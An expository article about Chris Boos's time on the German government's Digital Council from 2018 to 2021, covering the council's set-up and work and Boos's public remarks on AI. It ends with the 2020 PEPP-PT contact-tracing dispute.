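# Chris Boos on the German government's Digital Council, 2018–2021

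## The founding of the Digital Council and the appointment of Boos, 2018

The Digital Council (Digitalrat) was an unpaid panel of experts that advised the German federal government on digitalization from August 2018 to autumn 2021, during Angela Merkel's last term as chancellor. It began with ten members, including professors, company founders and a former state secretary, the top rank of official in a German ministry. The council had no decision-making power. It met in confidence and published no recommendations, so it is hard to trace its advice to any one member. One of the ten was Hans-Christian "Chris" Boos, the founder of the German artificial intelligence company arago.

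Boos was chief executive of arago in 2018. Expert Marketplace's *Ex-State Secretary Suder becomes Chairwoman of the Digital Council*, a notice from a speakers' agency, describes the company's business as the "Research and Commercialization of AI". Boos thus made his living by developing and selling AI, which is the part of his background that matters for the appointment. He also invested in other companies and start-ups and sat on boards, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *E-governance expert Peter Parycek appointed to the Digital Council* (2018), a press release from another member's research institute. In July 2019, the news agency report *Digital Council member Boos recommends focus on "autonomous driving"* (dpa, 2019) called him a "renowned computer scientist", but by then his seat on the council was part of his reputation.

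### From the coalition agreement to the first meeting

The council started as one sentence in the agreement by which Merkel's Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a government in early 2018. The agreement ran to 177 pages, nearly 15 of them on digitalization. The sentence committed the government to appoint a digital council that would allow a close exchange between politicians and experts from Germany and abroad. Budish, Gasser and Eigen, in *German Digital Council*, a case study that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published in April 2021, trace the whole body back to that line. (Gasser was a member of the council, and the study draws on interviews with members and officials.)

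Merkel announced the council to parliament on 21 March 2018. Its task was to understand the full extent of the social changes that digitalization was causing, and to advise the whole government so that new findings would quickly become policy. On 16 May she described its role more modestly, saying it should advise on things "we don't yet know so well". Both statements appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zusammensetzung und Arbeitsweise des Digitalrats der Bundesregierung* (2018), a printed set of opposition questions with the government's answers.

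In late May 2018, just back from the Chinese technology hub of Shenzhen, Merkel met a group of AI experts behind closed doors and asked them to be frank. *Germany's falling behind on tech, and Merkel knows it* (Delcker, 2018) reports that one participant recalled her saying, "I'm used to bad news." She was also moving digital policy into her own office, the Federal Chancellery. According to the Berlin Policy Journal, responsibility went to Helge Braun, the head of the Chancellery, and Dorothee Bär, the commissioner for digitalization, with a new department to support the work.

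The decree that set up the council is dated 7 August 2018. It gave the council the task of advising the government on digital change in society, working life, the economy and public administration, according to the Chancellery's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2019). In a video podcast of 18 August, Merkel asked for a body "that asks us uncomfortable questions". She named four topics for it: broadband, the federal programme for digital schools, an online portal for citizens, and AI. The cabinet appointed the ten members on 22 August, and they first met the same day.

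### How the Chancellery chose the members

German expert commissions often negotiate their membership, with each interest group concerned filling a seat or two. According to Budish and colleagues, Chancellery officials instead began by agreeing on criteria. They wanted a small group, willing to put in the work, with a mix of genders, backgrounds and personalities. Members should have experience in government or private business and be independent, which ruled out people from big companies, unions or political parties.

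The officials then made a long list of candidates from informal talks with trusted advisers and from web searches. They took no formal nominations from organizations such as parties and unions. They shortened the list through desk research and by asking the ministries, and a senior member of Merkel's staff interviewed some of the candidates. They chose this process partly for speed, since the council had only part of a legislative term to work in, and partly because they wanted new faces. "You can't learn a lot just talking to the same people," one official told the Harvard researchers. Officials knew the approach was risky, and several of the organizations left out complained, in public and in private.

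Stephanie Kaiser, the founder of a health start-up, recalled in the German government's podcast *Aus Regierungskreisen* (2021) that she had not expected to be asked to join the Digital Council and had said yes at once. Ijad Madisch, another founder, was sceptical when he joined and knew business much better than politics.

The members' posts in the table follow Fraunhofer FOKUS. The last column sums up what each person chiefly brought.

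| Member | Post in August 2018 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Katrin Suder (chair) | Former state secretary, Ministry of Defence | Government and management |
| Chris Boos | Founder and chief executive, arago; investor | Artificial intelligence |
| Urs Gasser | Executive director, Berkman Klein Center; professor, Harvard Law School | Law and the internet |
| Stephanie Kaiser | Founder and manager, Heartbeat Labs | Digital health start-ups |
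| Ijad Madisch | Co-founder and chief executive, ResearchGate | Online network for scientists |
| Viktor Mayer-Schönberger | Professor, Oxford Internet Institute | Internet governance and regulation |
| Beth Simone Noveck | Law professor, New York University; chief innovation officer, New Jersey | Innovation in government |
| Peter Parycek | Head of the Competence Center Public IT, Fraunhofer FOKUS | Digital public administration |
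| Ada Pellert | Rector, FernUniversität in Hagen | Higher education |
| Andreas Weigend | Scientist, author and consultant; formerly chief scientist of Amazon | Data science |

Boos was the only one of the ten whose company's main product was AI. Madisch and Kaiser had also founded technology companies, but for science and health, and most of the professors worked on law, regulation or public administration. Boos also met the criteria by having a business background and his own company, but that he was chosen for these reasons is an inference from the criteria. The government gave parliament a specific reason for choosing Suder, the chair, but not for choosing any other member, and the Harvard researchers reported on the selection without discussing individual candidates.

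Budish and colleagues report that one member, whom they do not name, stepped down soon after the council formed, being "not a good fit with the group". Their list of the nine remaining members includes everyone from August 2018 except Weigend, so he was presumably the one who left. Of the ten, Weigend's background in data science was probably the closest to Boos's.

### The bylaws

The council's bylaws (Geschäftsordnung) gave it three purposes. It was to ask critical and constructive questions about government projects, pointing out weaknesses and giving examples of good practice. It was to alert the government to technical and economic developments early enough for the government to get involved in them. Finally, it was to be a symbol of digitalization and to stand for innovation and the joy of experimenting.

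The bylaws limited the work to six focus areas:

- the digital state, including e-government and going beyond it
- changes in work and the economy through digitization and new technologies
- data and society, covering regulation, competition, use and business models
- skills and further training
- the start-up scene
- mindset, culture and awareness of risk

They also excluded digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and research, saying that other forums already covered these. The result is a bit strange given Merkel's four topics of 18 August. The citizens' portal belongs under the digital state, and the schools programme has some connection with skills. Broadband was excluded because it is digital infrastructure. AI has no heading, although Merkel had asked for it and one of the council's members was an AI entrepreneur.

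The members probably saw AI as part of several areas, and it is unlikely that anyone meant to keep it out. Suder had asked them which subjects they wanted to lead, and settled the six areas with them and with the chancellor's office. AI fits easily under "new technologies" in the second area and under data in the third, and the Chancellery's 2019 letter lists it among the subjects of the council's papers. The opposition had already noticed that Merkel and Suder were naming different topics in August 2018, and asked which list would have priority. The government replied only that the council would give opinions on its own initiative or at the government's request, and would decide for itself how to work.

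The council had to meet the chancellor and key ministers at least twice a year, with working meetings in between. The chair led the meetings and prepared them with the Chancellery's digital policy department. Meetings and papers were confidential unless the participants agreed otherwise. Members also had to keep their consultations with the government confidential, including anything they learned between meetings, and only the council as a whole could decide to publish.

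### The objections in parliament

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that was then the largest in opposition, sent the government 27 written questions about the council. The Chancellery answered on 26 September 2018, and the Bundestag published the exchange as paper 19/4642.

The AfD asked why the members came only from academia and business, with nobody from civil society groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. The government replied that it had chosen individuals for their personalities, not as representatives of associations, and so had not left civil society out. It added that the members' international networks would bring in such voices. This reply is weak because the government could also have chosen an individual from civil society. The SPD, a governing party, regretted the same gap on the day of the appointments, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's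 otherwise warm welcome, *SPD begrüßt die Einsetzung des Digitalrates* (2018).

Merkel had called the council "schlagkräftig", roughly "hard-hitting", and the AfD asked what budget and authority justified the word. The government answered that the council had neither and needed neither, because its value lay in its members' experience. In November, the government told the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) that members received travel costs but no pay, and that it had not yet settled the size of an expense allowance (Deutscher Bundestag, *Pläne der Bundesregierung zur Digitalisierung*, 2018).

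The complaint about overlap had the widest support. The government already had, or was just setting up, several bodies for digital matters, and two of them are easy to confuse with the council. The digital cabinet (Digitalkabinett) was a committee of ministers. In an interview published by the Bundesregierung, Merkel said it was meant to pull together the digital work of nearly all the ministries. It could take decisions, but each ministry kept sole responsibility for its own projects, and the committee had met only four times by 2021, according to the Greens in a question reproduced in the Bundesregierung's *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2021). The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a body of outside experts, like the council, but it had to deliver ethical guidelines and concrete proposals for regulation. The council had a looser job, which the government described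 to the AfD as giving "impulses for innovation" and advice from outside.

That separates the three on paper but leaves open who would reconcile their advice if they disagreed. The AfD had also asked this, and the government merely referred back to its description of their different functions. When the AfD asked whether any existing advisory body or contract would end now that the council existed, the government answered only "No". The FDP wrote of an impenetrable web of commissions and councils. In November the Greens followed with 43 questions, many of them about the same problem, in *Digitalgremien der Bundesregierung* (Rößner, Christmann and colleagues, 2018).

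### Conflicts of interest and the case of Boos

The AfD also asked how the government would prevent conflicts between the members' advice and their private business as investors, consultants or founders, and which codes of conduct applied to them. The government cited no code of conduct and replied in one sentence that members received no exclusive information or other advantages that could create such conflicts.

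Boos sold AI and invested in start-ups. In 2018 the government was drawing up an AI strategy, and the start-up scene was one of the council's six areas, so his business interests could have conflicted with his role on the council. The government's design of the council made such conflicts possible, because the work was unpaid and nobody could expect a founder to give up a company for it.

The Chancellery's later position makes the September answer hard to accept. The council's second meeting, on 13 November 2018, brought its members together with Merkel, the finance, justice and transport ministers, and senior officials from several other ministries. In April 2019 the Chancellery refused a request for the papers from the meetings held up to then. The papers dealt with AI, e-government and the digital state. The Chancellery argued that they belonged to deliberations still in progress, and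 that the council's suggestions came at the very beginning of the government's own discussions. In that case the members, who had presumably seen the papers or helped to write them, knew things that neither the public nor arago's competitors knew.

The answer is partly defensible, because the council awarded no contracts and Boos was not free to pass on what was said there. But a founder bound by confidentiality can still bear in mind what he has heard when he plans his own products. The usual remedy is a rule that members declare their interests or sit out certain discussions, and Budish and colleagues mention no such rule in their summary of the bylaws. None of this is evidence that arago gained anything from the seat, and the government's letter and its answers to parliament contain no sign that it did. Still, the government denied that a conflict was possible when it could have made a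 rule to deal with one.

### Reception in business and the trade press

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the council on the day of the appointments and praised Suder in particular. Its president, Achim Berg, thought Germany's main problem was putting plans into practice, and his examples were almost exactly Merkel's four topics, including a strategy for AI (Bitkom, 2018). His point about implementation was awkward for a council that could recommend measures but had no means of carrying them out. The SPD worried that the council might obscure the fact that Merkel, Braun and Bär were responsible for coordinating digital policy.

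Schahinian (2018) repeated Berg's call for speed in *Digital Council to take Germany forward digitally*, a news item for the Hannover Messe trade fair. The item gave three of the ten members as examples, starting with Boos, whom it described as the founder of a specialist AI company.

In *Der Digitalrat*, published in a legal and business weekly, the Würzburg law professor Eric Hilgendorf (2018) listed half a dozen existing institutions with similar tasks and found it not quite clear why the country needed another. He nonetheless wished the council well and had hardly any doubt about the quality of its members. He saw a danger that politicians would use it as cover for decisions they had already made. To succeed, he thought, the council would need politicians who listened and the cooperation of the ministries' permanent staff. He also considered good public relations extremely important,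 since the experts had to win acceptance for their recommendations. The council's members instead kept their advice out of the press.

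## The council's work and its advice on data, public administration and AI

The council had no power of its own, so its advice could become policy only if ministers agreed to act on it. The members worked out a procedure for this as they went along. Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from interviews by Budish and colleagues.

### From a topic to a minister's promise

The bylaws allowed members to take on "sponsorships" for particular topics. Before every meeting, Suder spoke to each member individually so that the agenda reflected all their views and agreement would be easier to reach. A member who knew the subject well then usually prepared a first contribution for the others to challenge. Participants described several "alpha" personalities and "very direct, honest, and loud" discussions. The members argued until they had a common position, and whoever had prepared the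 subject often continued to lead the work on it. They ended each meeting by reviewing what had worked and what had not.

The council then presented a joint position to Merkel and the ministers, even where its members had started from different ideas, and did not attribute recommendations to individual members. The members believed that a single message was clearer and had more effect.

The council rarely met with the government. According to the Federal Chancellery, the council met internally on 4 October 2018, but the Chancellery has no list of who attended. After the session with Merkel and her ministers on 13 November, the council next met on 28 March 2019, and the Chancellery planned another meeting for that summer.

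The council kept a record of what ministers promised in meetings. At later meetings it showed slides listing the projects, each marked red, yellow or green according to its progress. Budish and colleagues call this "accountability through naming and shaming", and the members thought it worked. More formally, the digital cabinet regularly discussed the council's proposals and started their implementation, as the Bundesregierung (2021) told the Greens in June 2021.

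The ministries supplied the information on the slides and the council had no staff to check it, so a green mark meant only that a ministry had described its project as going well. One official told the Harvard researchers that the reports were at times inaccurate. Ministries sometimes reported work they were already doing, which used up a lot of meeting time. Some ministers made commitments in front of the council and then did not pass them on to their own officials.

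Getting the ministers' attention was hard too. The meetings were originally planned for the evening but took place in the morning, straight after cabinet, when ministers were often still thinking about the crisis of the day. Merkel's interest in the council was of limited help because German ministries are fairly independent of the chancellor's office. Many of their officials were sceptical at first of a new body that criticized how they worked.

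### The decision not to publish

In November 2018, Rößner and colleagues asked the government whether and by when the council would develop recommendations, and how the public would learn the results of its meetings. The council decided not to produce white papers or written sets of recommendations.

The members avoided publicity mainly for the sake of trust. Those who had worked in government knew that getting something done often meant working behind the scenes. The members thought that ministries would be less open with a council that criticized them in public, and that publicity would draw it into party politics. They also wanted to spend their time on what they called "field" work, meaning workshops, training for ministers and their staff, and direct help with projects. The work at times reportedly amounted to a part-time job.

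When the Chancellery refused to release the council's papers in 2019, it wrote that publishing fragments of a discussion too early could prevent the ministries from debating the issues without outside influence. That is a reason to delay publication until a decision has been made, but not to keep the council's advice secret afterwards.

Other commissions put pressure on the ministries by publishing a report and then discussing it in the national media. One official pointed out that the council's choice gave up this leverage. Parliament also learned little about the council's work. The Deutscher Bundestag recorded that, when asked how its digital committee would hear about this work, the government replied only that it would involve the committee appropriately and in the usual way.

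The members had trouble measuring their own effect, partly because they had no papers to point to. They tried "objectives and key results", a method that sets a goal and a few numbers to measure progress towards it, but gave up because they could not find suitable numbers. The fact that 50 senior officials had been trained in digital skills, for instance, would not show what they later did differently. The council decided instead to judge itself by changes in officials' mindset and skills, which are even harder for an outsider to check.

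### Training in agile methods and digital skills

Training was the most direct form of the council's field work. Members set up and ran workshops in which civil servants from several ministries, including state secretaries, practised agile working and design thinking. In agile working, a team builds something in short steps and corrects it after each one, rather than fixing every requirement at the start. Design thinking starts from what users need. Both methods are common in software companies but were unfamiliar in much of the German civil service. One official recalled that people in the ministries had been sceptical at first, but that every ministry now described its work in these terms. This account is evidence that the ministries adopted the vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that they changed how they worked.

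The council also wanted to connect the civil servants who were already pushing for digital change. The government followed its strong recommendation to let staff apply for the ada fellowship, a year-long programme on new technology for managers from business and public administration, and has taken part since 2019. The fellows became the core of an internal network of "digital ambassadors" from different ministries. The council also encouraged the state's leadership academy to revise its curriculum.

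The council's best-documented influence on staffing is a working group called PersDiV, short for "personnel in the digital administration". The digital cabinet set it up across the ministries because the administration needed more digital skills and expected about 40 per cent of its staff to leave because of their age. In its answer to the Greens, the federal government cited the group as an example of how the digital cabinet had followed up the council's proposals. This is stronger evidence than most because it comes from the government and not from the council's members. The group's work led to a new federal digital academy.

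The council supported *Stadt Land DatenFluss*, a free data literacy app that the German Adult Education Association produced for the general public. It also backed a national initiative for digital education that began in February 2021 with Merkel as its chair.

One official credited the council with helping the government to give up paper. The Chancellery was the first to follow its recommendations, and other agencies followed slowly. By June 2021 the cabinet had decided to end paper-based communication between federal authorities. The government listed the decision among its achievements without mentioning the council, so only the official's account supports the council's role in it.

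### DigitalService4Germany

Training could help officials commission better software, but the government also needed people to write it. Documentation requirements and long development cycles had held up earlier government projects. DigitalService4Germany, a software unit owned by the federal government but outside its normal administrative structure, was meant to avoid these problems. Budish and colleagues report that council members drew on their experience as entrepreneurs to help from the start with both the general concept and the details of management and decision-making.

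The government built the new unit from a small existing company, 4Germany, which it took over. The Chancellery asked the finance ministry for consent in March 2020, and the ministry agreed in August. The government founded the unit on 21 October 2020. At the end of September, 4Germany had the equivalent of eight full-time staff, none of them in product development. By June 2021 there were 33, including 18 developing products.

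The Chancellery's budget provided €9.525 million for 2020 to 2022, mainly for this growth. Ministries paid for their own projects, and the plan was for the unit to support itself from 2023.

Budish and colleagues counted 30 employees and four projects in March 2021. According to the government, work on two of the four began only in April, so the March figure presumably includes projects that the unit had agreed to but not yet started. The four were:

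- a website on which pensioners could file a simplified tax return, for the finance ministry
- a platform on which public health offices could share knowledge during the pandemic, for the health ministry
- research into why people did not use the online function of their identity cards, for the interior ministry
- a free portal for federal law and court decisions, for the justice ministry

The health project was an example of the new way of working. Before settling on a design, the team spent seven weeks conducting more than 70 interviews with people in the public health service. From these it derived four basic functions, including a knowledge database and an address book. It then adapted open-source software that already did much of what the health offices needed, and tested it with them.

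The unit was not as free of the old rules as its design suggests. Budish and colleagues mention performance-based salaries, which matter because software developers can earn more in the private sector. The government exempted the product developers from the rule against paying them better than other public employees. The rule still applied to the central staff and the staff running the unit's fellowship programmes, and the government agreed to review this difference after a year.

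### The data strategy

The data strategy is the clearest example of the council putting a subject on the government's agenda. Fairly early on, the members drew attention to the use of data in the economy and society, above all non-personal data, such as machine readings. Merkel and several ministers took up the idea, and the Chancellery was asked to write a strategy. The members advised on the key points, published in December 2019, and on many drafts of the full text. The cabinet adopted the strategy in January 2021.

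The council raised the issue and commented on drafts of the strategy, the Chancellery wrote it, and the cabinet made the decision. Budish and colleagues do not identify any passage that came from the council, and it would be wrong to read the strategy as a statement of the council's views.

The text called for wider access to data while keeping the existing level of data protection. At a hearing in February 2021, outside experts welcomed it as a good analysis of the problem but wanted more concrete measures and faster action on those it already contained, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021). In June, the government reported that over 70 per cent of the measures were under way and about 5 per cent were finished.

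### Register modernization

On the data strategy, the chancellor was willing and the members had a document to comment on. Register modernization was harder because the governing parties disagreed among themselves.

German authorities keep separate registers for residents, for births and marriages, for land and for much else. Someone applying for a benefit may need to get a birth certificate from one office and take it to another, because the second office cannot look up the record itself. In countries with more advanced digital administration, the second office queries the register electronically.

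For this to work, both offices must be sure they mean the same person. Names are not enough, since people share them, change them and spell them differently. The simplest solution is a unique number for each person, used in every register. But such a number also makes it easier to combine all of a person's records into a profile.

Germany had such a number only for tax. Its federal structure had kept the registers apart, and there were strong concerns about data protection. These went back partly to a 1983 ruling on the national census, in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognized individuals' right to control the use of their personal data. Earlier attempts at a legal framework had failed because the governing parties could not compromise.

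The council's members held well over 200 conversations with the people who had to agree, namely decision-makers in the ministries and politicians from both governing parties. Budish and colleagues write that the members' political independence helped, and that the talks built enough trust to set up a high-level group that could take decisions. That group designed a system for linking the registers and drafted a law that used the existing tax number as the common identifier. By the time the Harvard case study appeared in April 2021, the Bundestag had passed the law and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, had approved it.

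Using the tax number avoided introducing a new one, but it did not remove the worry about profiles. The two parties were still now willing to accept a compromise, and according to this account, the council's contribution was to bring them to that point. This work looks more like mediation than the expert advice that the coalition agreement had promised, and most of it must have taken place outside the council's few meetings with the chancellor.

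The account comes from people who were involved. In June 2021 the German government confirmed that the law was in place and counted it among the Chancellery's successes, but did not mention the council in connection with it. The 200 conversations are a good reason to believe that the council's members mattered, but they do not show that the parties would have failed to agree without the members.

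### AI

The federal government's AI strategy was well under way before the council existed. In the Bundesregierung's *Podcast vom 23.06.2018* (2018), Merkel said the government was working on key points and wanted to adopt the strategy in the autumn. The government completed the key points on 18 July, five weeks before the cabinet appointed the council (Bundesregierung, 2018). They drew on work in the ministries, the recommendations of an earlier expert forum, and a hearing of experts that Merkel had called on 29 May, presumably the closed-door meeting after her trip to Shenzhen.

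The Left party asked what part the council would play in preparing, carrying out and evaluating the strategy. The Bundesregierung (2018) answered on 5 November that the strategy fell within the council's remit and that the council "will" give opinions on it. This wording suggests that the council had not yet done so, though the cabinet was to adopt the text ten days later. The ministries for the economy, research and labour were in charge of the drafting. Asked how it had drawn on outside expertise, the government named an online consultation and six expert forums. The Data Ethics Commission had by then made public recommendations for the strategy.

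The council dealt with AI in some form. The papers that the Chancellery withheld in 2019, on AI among other subjects, included two presentations. One, for the meeting of 13 November 2018, covered e-government and the digital state. The Chancellery gave only the start of the other's title, "Eckpunkte" (key points). By elimination, this was probably the presentation on AI, and it may have concerned the government's own key points of July, which had the same word in their title. The Chancellery did not say who wrote the presentation or when the members discussed it.

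If they discussed the strategy on 13 November, they were too late to change much. Bitkom (2018) was already commenting on it the next day. The cabinet planned to adopt it on the 15th, and did so at its retreat in Potsdam. A discussion at the internal meeting in October would have left more time for changes.

No council opinion on the 2018 AI strategy or its 2020 update has come to light, although by 2020 the members had been at work long enough to contribute to the update from the beginning. Budish and colleagues record no recommendation specific to AI. Confidentiality could explain the gap, but Budish and colleagues were still able to describe the council's part in the data strategy and the register law. If the members had regarded the AI strategy as one of their main successes, they would probably have said so in the interviews. Most likely, they discussed AI but had little effect on the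 strategy itself, at least in 2018.

The council's documented work closest to AI is therefore its advice on the data strategy. Many AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and Merkel had said in her June podcast that the mass of data now available made much more possible in AI. Advice on making data easier to use thus had consequences for AI companies. But Budish and colleagues present it as advice on data for the economy and society, and calling it the council's AI policy would overstate it.

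### Boos's share of the work

Boos attended a meeting with the government on 13 November 2018, for which the Chancellery's attendance list begins with "all members of the Digital Council". He was still a member when the Harvard case study came out in April 2021. There is no record of which topics he led or what he said in the meetings.

The researchers promised their interviewees confidentiality and named them only with their consent. They describe how members took charge of topics but do not say who handled which. Any of the anonymous remarks in the study could be Boos's or someone else's.

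Boos cannot be credited with any one part of this work, though he presumably had some say in all of it, since the council reached joint positions through debate. AI would have been the natural subject for him to prepare. The data strategy was close to his business, but data was also the field of Mayer-Schönberger, who worked on internet regulation at Oxford. Boos, Kaiser and Madisch could each have been among the entrepreneurs who helped with DigitalService4Germany. Register modernization was closest to the work of Parycek, the specialist in digital administration, but Budish and colleagues do not say who held the 200 conversations.

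## What Boos said in public while a member

Boos gave interviews and talks throughout his time on the Digital Council, nearly all about AI. Since the council attributed nothing to individual members, these are the best evidence of what he thought about the topics it worked on. They do not show what he told Merkel in private, and in several he was also promoting the kind of product that arago sold.

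### Remarks on the council and use of the title

Boos is not known to have commented publicly on the council's meetings, advice or results. The confidentiality rule and the members' decision not to publish probably explain most of this. Members could still talk about the council in general terms. In May 2021, for example, Madisch answered a question on a German government podcast about whether the government had listened to the members or had appointed them only because it looked good.

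The closest thing to a remark by Boos about Merkel is second-hand. *Hans-Christian (Chris) Boos*, a page on the site of the speakers' agency Expert Marketplace, quotes the newspaper Die Welt as reporting that he wanted a "welcoming culture for innovation" from her, and that "sitting out is not the solution". The agency gives no date for the article, so he may have said this before he joined the council.

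Boos appeared in public with the people he was advising. In 2018 he and Dorothee Bär discussed "How digitally does Germany think?" at DMEXCO, a digital marketing fair, according to DMEXCO's *What is artificial intelligence doing to our society?* In March 2019 he was due to join Helge Braun on a panel about AI and society at a research summit in Berlin. Around June 2019 he went to Schloss Meseberg, the government's guest house, where the cabinet, employers and unions were discussing AI, using the company Bosch as their example. Bundesregierung's *Discussions for the Future at Schloss Meseberg* introduces him as "Chris Boos from the digital council" and reports remarks by Merkel and her finance minister, but none by him.

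Hosts and organizers often mentioned his membership. Expert Marketplace put it near the top of its sales page and added that he "shapes the discussion" on digitization and data ethics "at the highest level". Customers could not check this claim because the council met in confidence. In *On Radical AI, UBI, Trust & Bias*, the podcast host Bozesan called him "tech advisor to the German Chancellor", which sounds like a personal appointment, though he was one of ten council members. Membership was unpaid, but the title evidently helped promote him as a speaker. Boos did not always use it himself. The slides of a talk he gave in September 2019 show only his name, his company and his Twitter handle.

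### AI, work and innovation

In March 2018, five months before his appointment, Boos set out his business case for AI in an interview with the consultancy Roland Berger, *Reinventing your company for the digital age with AI* (2018). He argued that about 80 per cent of what businesses do follows set processes, so AI could run 80 per cent of industry, including services. He gave no source for the figure. His argument also assumes that AI can run anything that follows a process, which a sceptic would want him to show.

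Boos was worried about platform companies, which take over both control and profit margin by placing themselves between producers and customers. In his view, established companies needed a new business model to compete, and AI could not invent one but could keep the existing business going while managers looked for one. He therefore advised companies to start with efficiency projects. He predicted that if "we" built a wall to keep AI out, "we will no longer be part of the G20" within five years.

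His next long interview, Deutsche Telekom's *We do not all learn to be a programmer*, dates from August 2018, the month of his appointment, and introduces him only as arago's founder and chief executive. In it he said that AI can find new solutions, but only by drawing on experience people already have. This matches arago's technology, HIRO ("Human Intelligence Robotically Optimised"), which the company sold as a way to use its customers' own expertise.

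Boos dismissed the fear of killer robots as "nonsense" that distracted people from the economic changes they should be discussing. He saw no evidence for it and asked why machines would want to kill anyone. That is a fair reply to science fiction, but not to the more serious worry that a system with no ill will could do great harm while pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly.

He was just as relaxed about jobs, telling Deutsche Telekom that even if machines did everything people do today, plenty of other work would need doing. He compared AI to the steam engine, which had not been bad for humankind but had forced it through a difficult change from one economy to another. He thought society had a duty to people whose jobs disappeared, because their experience was still valuable, and that schools should teach philosophy as well as programming. Both points fall under subjects in the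 council's bylaws, namely changes in work, and skills and further training.

He was more sceptical about regulation. Asked whether AI needed ethical rules, possibly in law, he said he would prefer people to agree on shared values. He argued that a racist machine had copied a person's conduct, so people should have that discussion with each other. But a company can use one such system on millions of people, which is a good reason to have rules for the machine too. He also wanted Europeans to regulate problems when they arose instead of imagining them in advance. The Data Ethics Commission was about to start drafting proposals of the kind he distrusted. As the head of an AI company, he had an obvious interest in lighter regulation, though he may well have believed all this anyway.

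Broadband was one of the four topics Merkel gave the council that August. Boos supported it but doubted that gigabit connections for everyone would solve much, since his own connection in Silicon Valley was "far from robust".

By 2019 his claims had grown. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Forschungsgipfel, 2019), the brochure for the research summit in March, stated that HIRO could control any process in a company, from IT to complete business operations. It listed Boos as a member of a parliamentary inquiry into AI and did not mention the Digital Council. In September, Boos showed an audience in Bad Homburg a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Boos, 2019), that extended the claim to the whole economy: "Anything that is a process can and will be run by an AI." Another slide cited a World Economic Forum estimate that machines did 29 per cent of work tasks in 2018 and would do 52 per cent by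 2025. Boos's own prediction went much further, although he set no date.

In the slides, Boos also explained why he expected AI to end the industrial age. Industry made goods cheap by making them all alike, and he quoted Henry Ford's offer of a car in any colour "so long as it is black". AI would allow automation without limiting variety. People would then work at looking after one another or creating new things, as artists, inventors and pioneers. He called Europe's version of this future "Humanism 2.0", and one of its principles was "curiosity before security".

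In July 2019 the news agency dpa reported, with his council title in the headline, that he recommended a focus on autonomous driving. This was the closest he came to giving public policy advice as a member. The September slides suggest his reasons. They describe carmaking as Germany's sample industry, with 820,500 workers and a fifth of domestic industrial revenue. They also include an estimate, with no calculation, that self-driving vehicles would make transport and logistics at least 15 times as productive.

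One of Boos's lecture slides reads that AI "is not a question of data, policy or capital" but "a question of doing it". Other slides describe learning from little data as a real challenge and a shortage of data as an imagined one. Less than three months later, the government published the key points of its data strategy, on which the council was advising. The slides make it harder to credit Boos with that strategy, because he was not telling audiences that access to data was Germany's main problem with AI. But a lecture slogan proves little about what he said in meetings, and he could have supported the strategy for other reasons.

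The housing trade magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute introduced Boos as a member of the council in *Von der Steinzeit bis ins Weltall* (2021), an interview published before an industry event where he was to speak. He rated Germany and Europe as strong in AI research, weaker in development and very weak in application. He said young AI companies could find early investors, but their owners then had to sell quickly because Europeans expected immediate revenue and profit. These remarks directly concern the start-up scene, which was another of the council's topics, and his own interests as a founder and investor.

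He blamed the weak application on Germany's success. Companies were so good at their industrial processes, he said, that they used AI only to improve what they already did, and their more fundamental projects never got beyond pilots and prototypes. In 2018 he had told companies to start with this sort of efficiency project. The two positions are compatible if efficiency was only meant to give companies time for bigger changes, but by 2021 he evidently thought that most had stopped at the first step. He now also warned employers against just keeping the savings. Automation gives people time, he said, but they can be creative only if someone gives them a job that lets them use that time.

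Asked about life in 20 years, he named three trends that AI would help along: shared but individual mobility, an end to urbanization, and medicine fitted to each patient. He also expected a return to lifelong learning, with technology in a supporting role. In October 2021, as the council's term was ending, he gave a keynote at an IT security event, still under a title predicting that AI would end the industrial age (it-sa 365, *Special Keynote with Chris Boos*, 2021).

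### The contact-tracing dispute of spring 2020

Boos was most visible during the first months of the pandemic, as spokesperson for Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), a project to provide common technology for apps that warn people who have been near someone with COVID-19. He told the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* that the project began when he met Thomas Wiegand, the head of the Fraunhofer HHI research institute. The same day, the two talked to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. They had seen digital tracing work in China and wondered whether a democracy could do it while protecting privacy. Eight governments soon announced their support, according to an article from bpb, Germany's civic education agency, which called Boos the country's "top artificial intelligence cheerleader".

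The dispute was over whether phones or a central server should match contacts. Suppose Anna and Ben sit together on a train for 20 minutes, and their phones exchange temporary codes over Bluetooth and store them. A few days later, Anna tests positive. In a decentralized system, Anna's phone uploads the codes it sent, and a server sends them to all users' phones. Ben's phone finds a code from the train among them and warns him. The server has no record that the two were together. In a central system, Anna's phone uploads the codes it received, including Ben's. The server identifies Ben's phone from his code and notifies him. Whoever runs the server can then see that the two phones were close to each other.

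PEPP-PT at first included researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL and KU Leuven, who had designed a decentralized protocol called DP3T. On 16 April 2020 the project removed all mention of DP3T from its website without telling them. The next day it briefly posted one short document. Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer at ETH, emailed Boos demanding that he remove the university's name and logo from the site, and told a reporter that the affair had "descended into farce". CoinDesk's *European contact tracing consortium faces wave of defections over centralization concerns* also quotes Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, who said her group could not stay in an organization that was not open about its decisions, design and code. PEPP-PT apologized for bad communication and published its full documents a day later.

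The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi read the documents and found that the server created each user's codes and permanently stored them with a link to that user's information. On 20 April more than 300 academics recommended decentralized designs in an open letter. James Larus of EPFL, who helped write it, told CoinDesk that a state could repurpose a central system for surveillance, and that people would not install a voluntary app unless they were sure of their privacy. On 24 April, in its *Offener Brief* (2020) to the health minister, Jens Spahn, the Chaos Computer Club called PEPP-PT with central matching the most problematic of the available designs.

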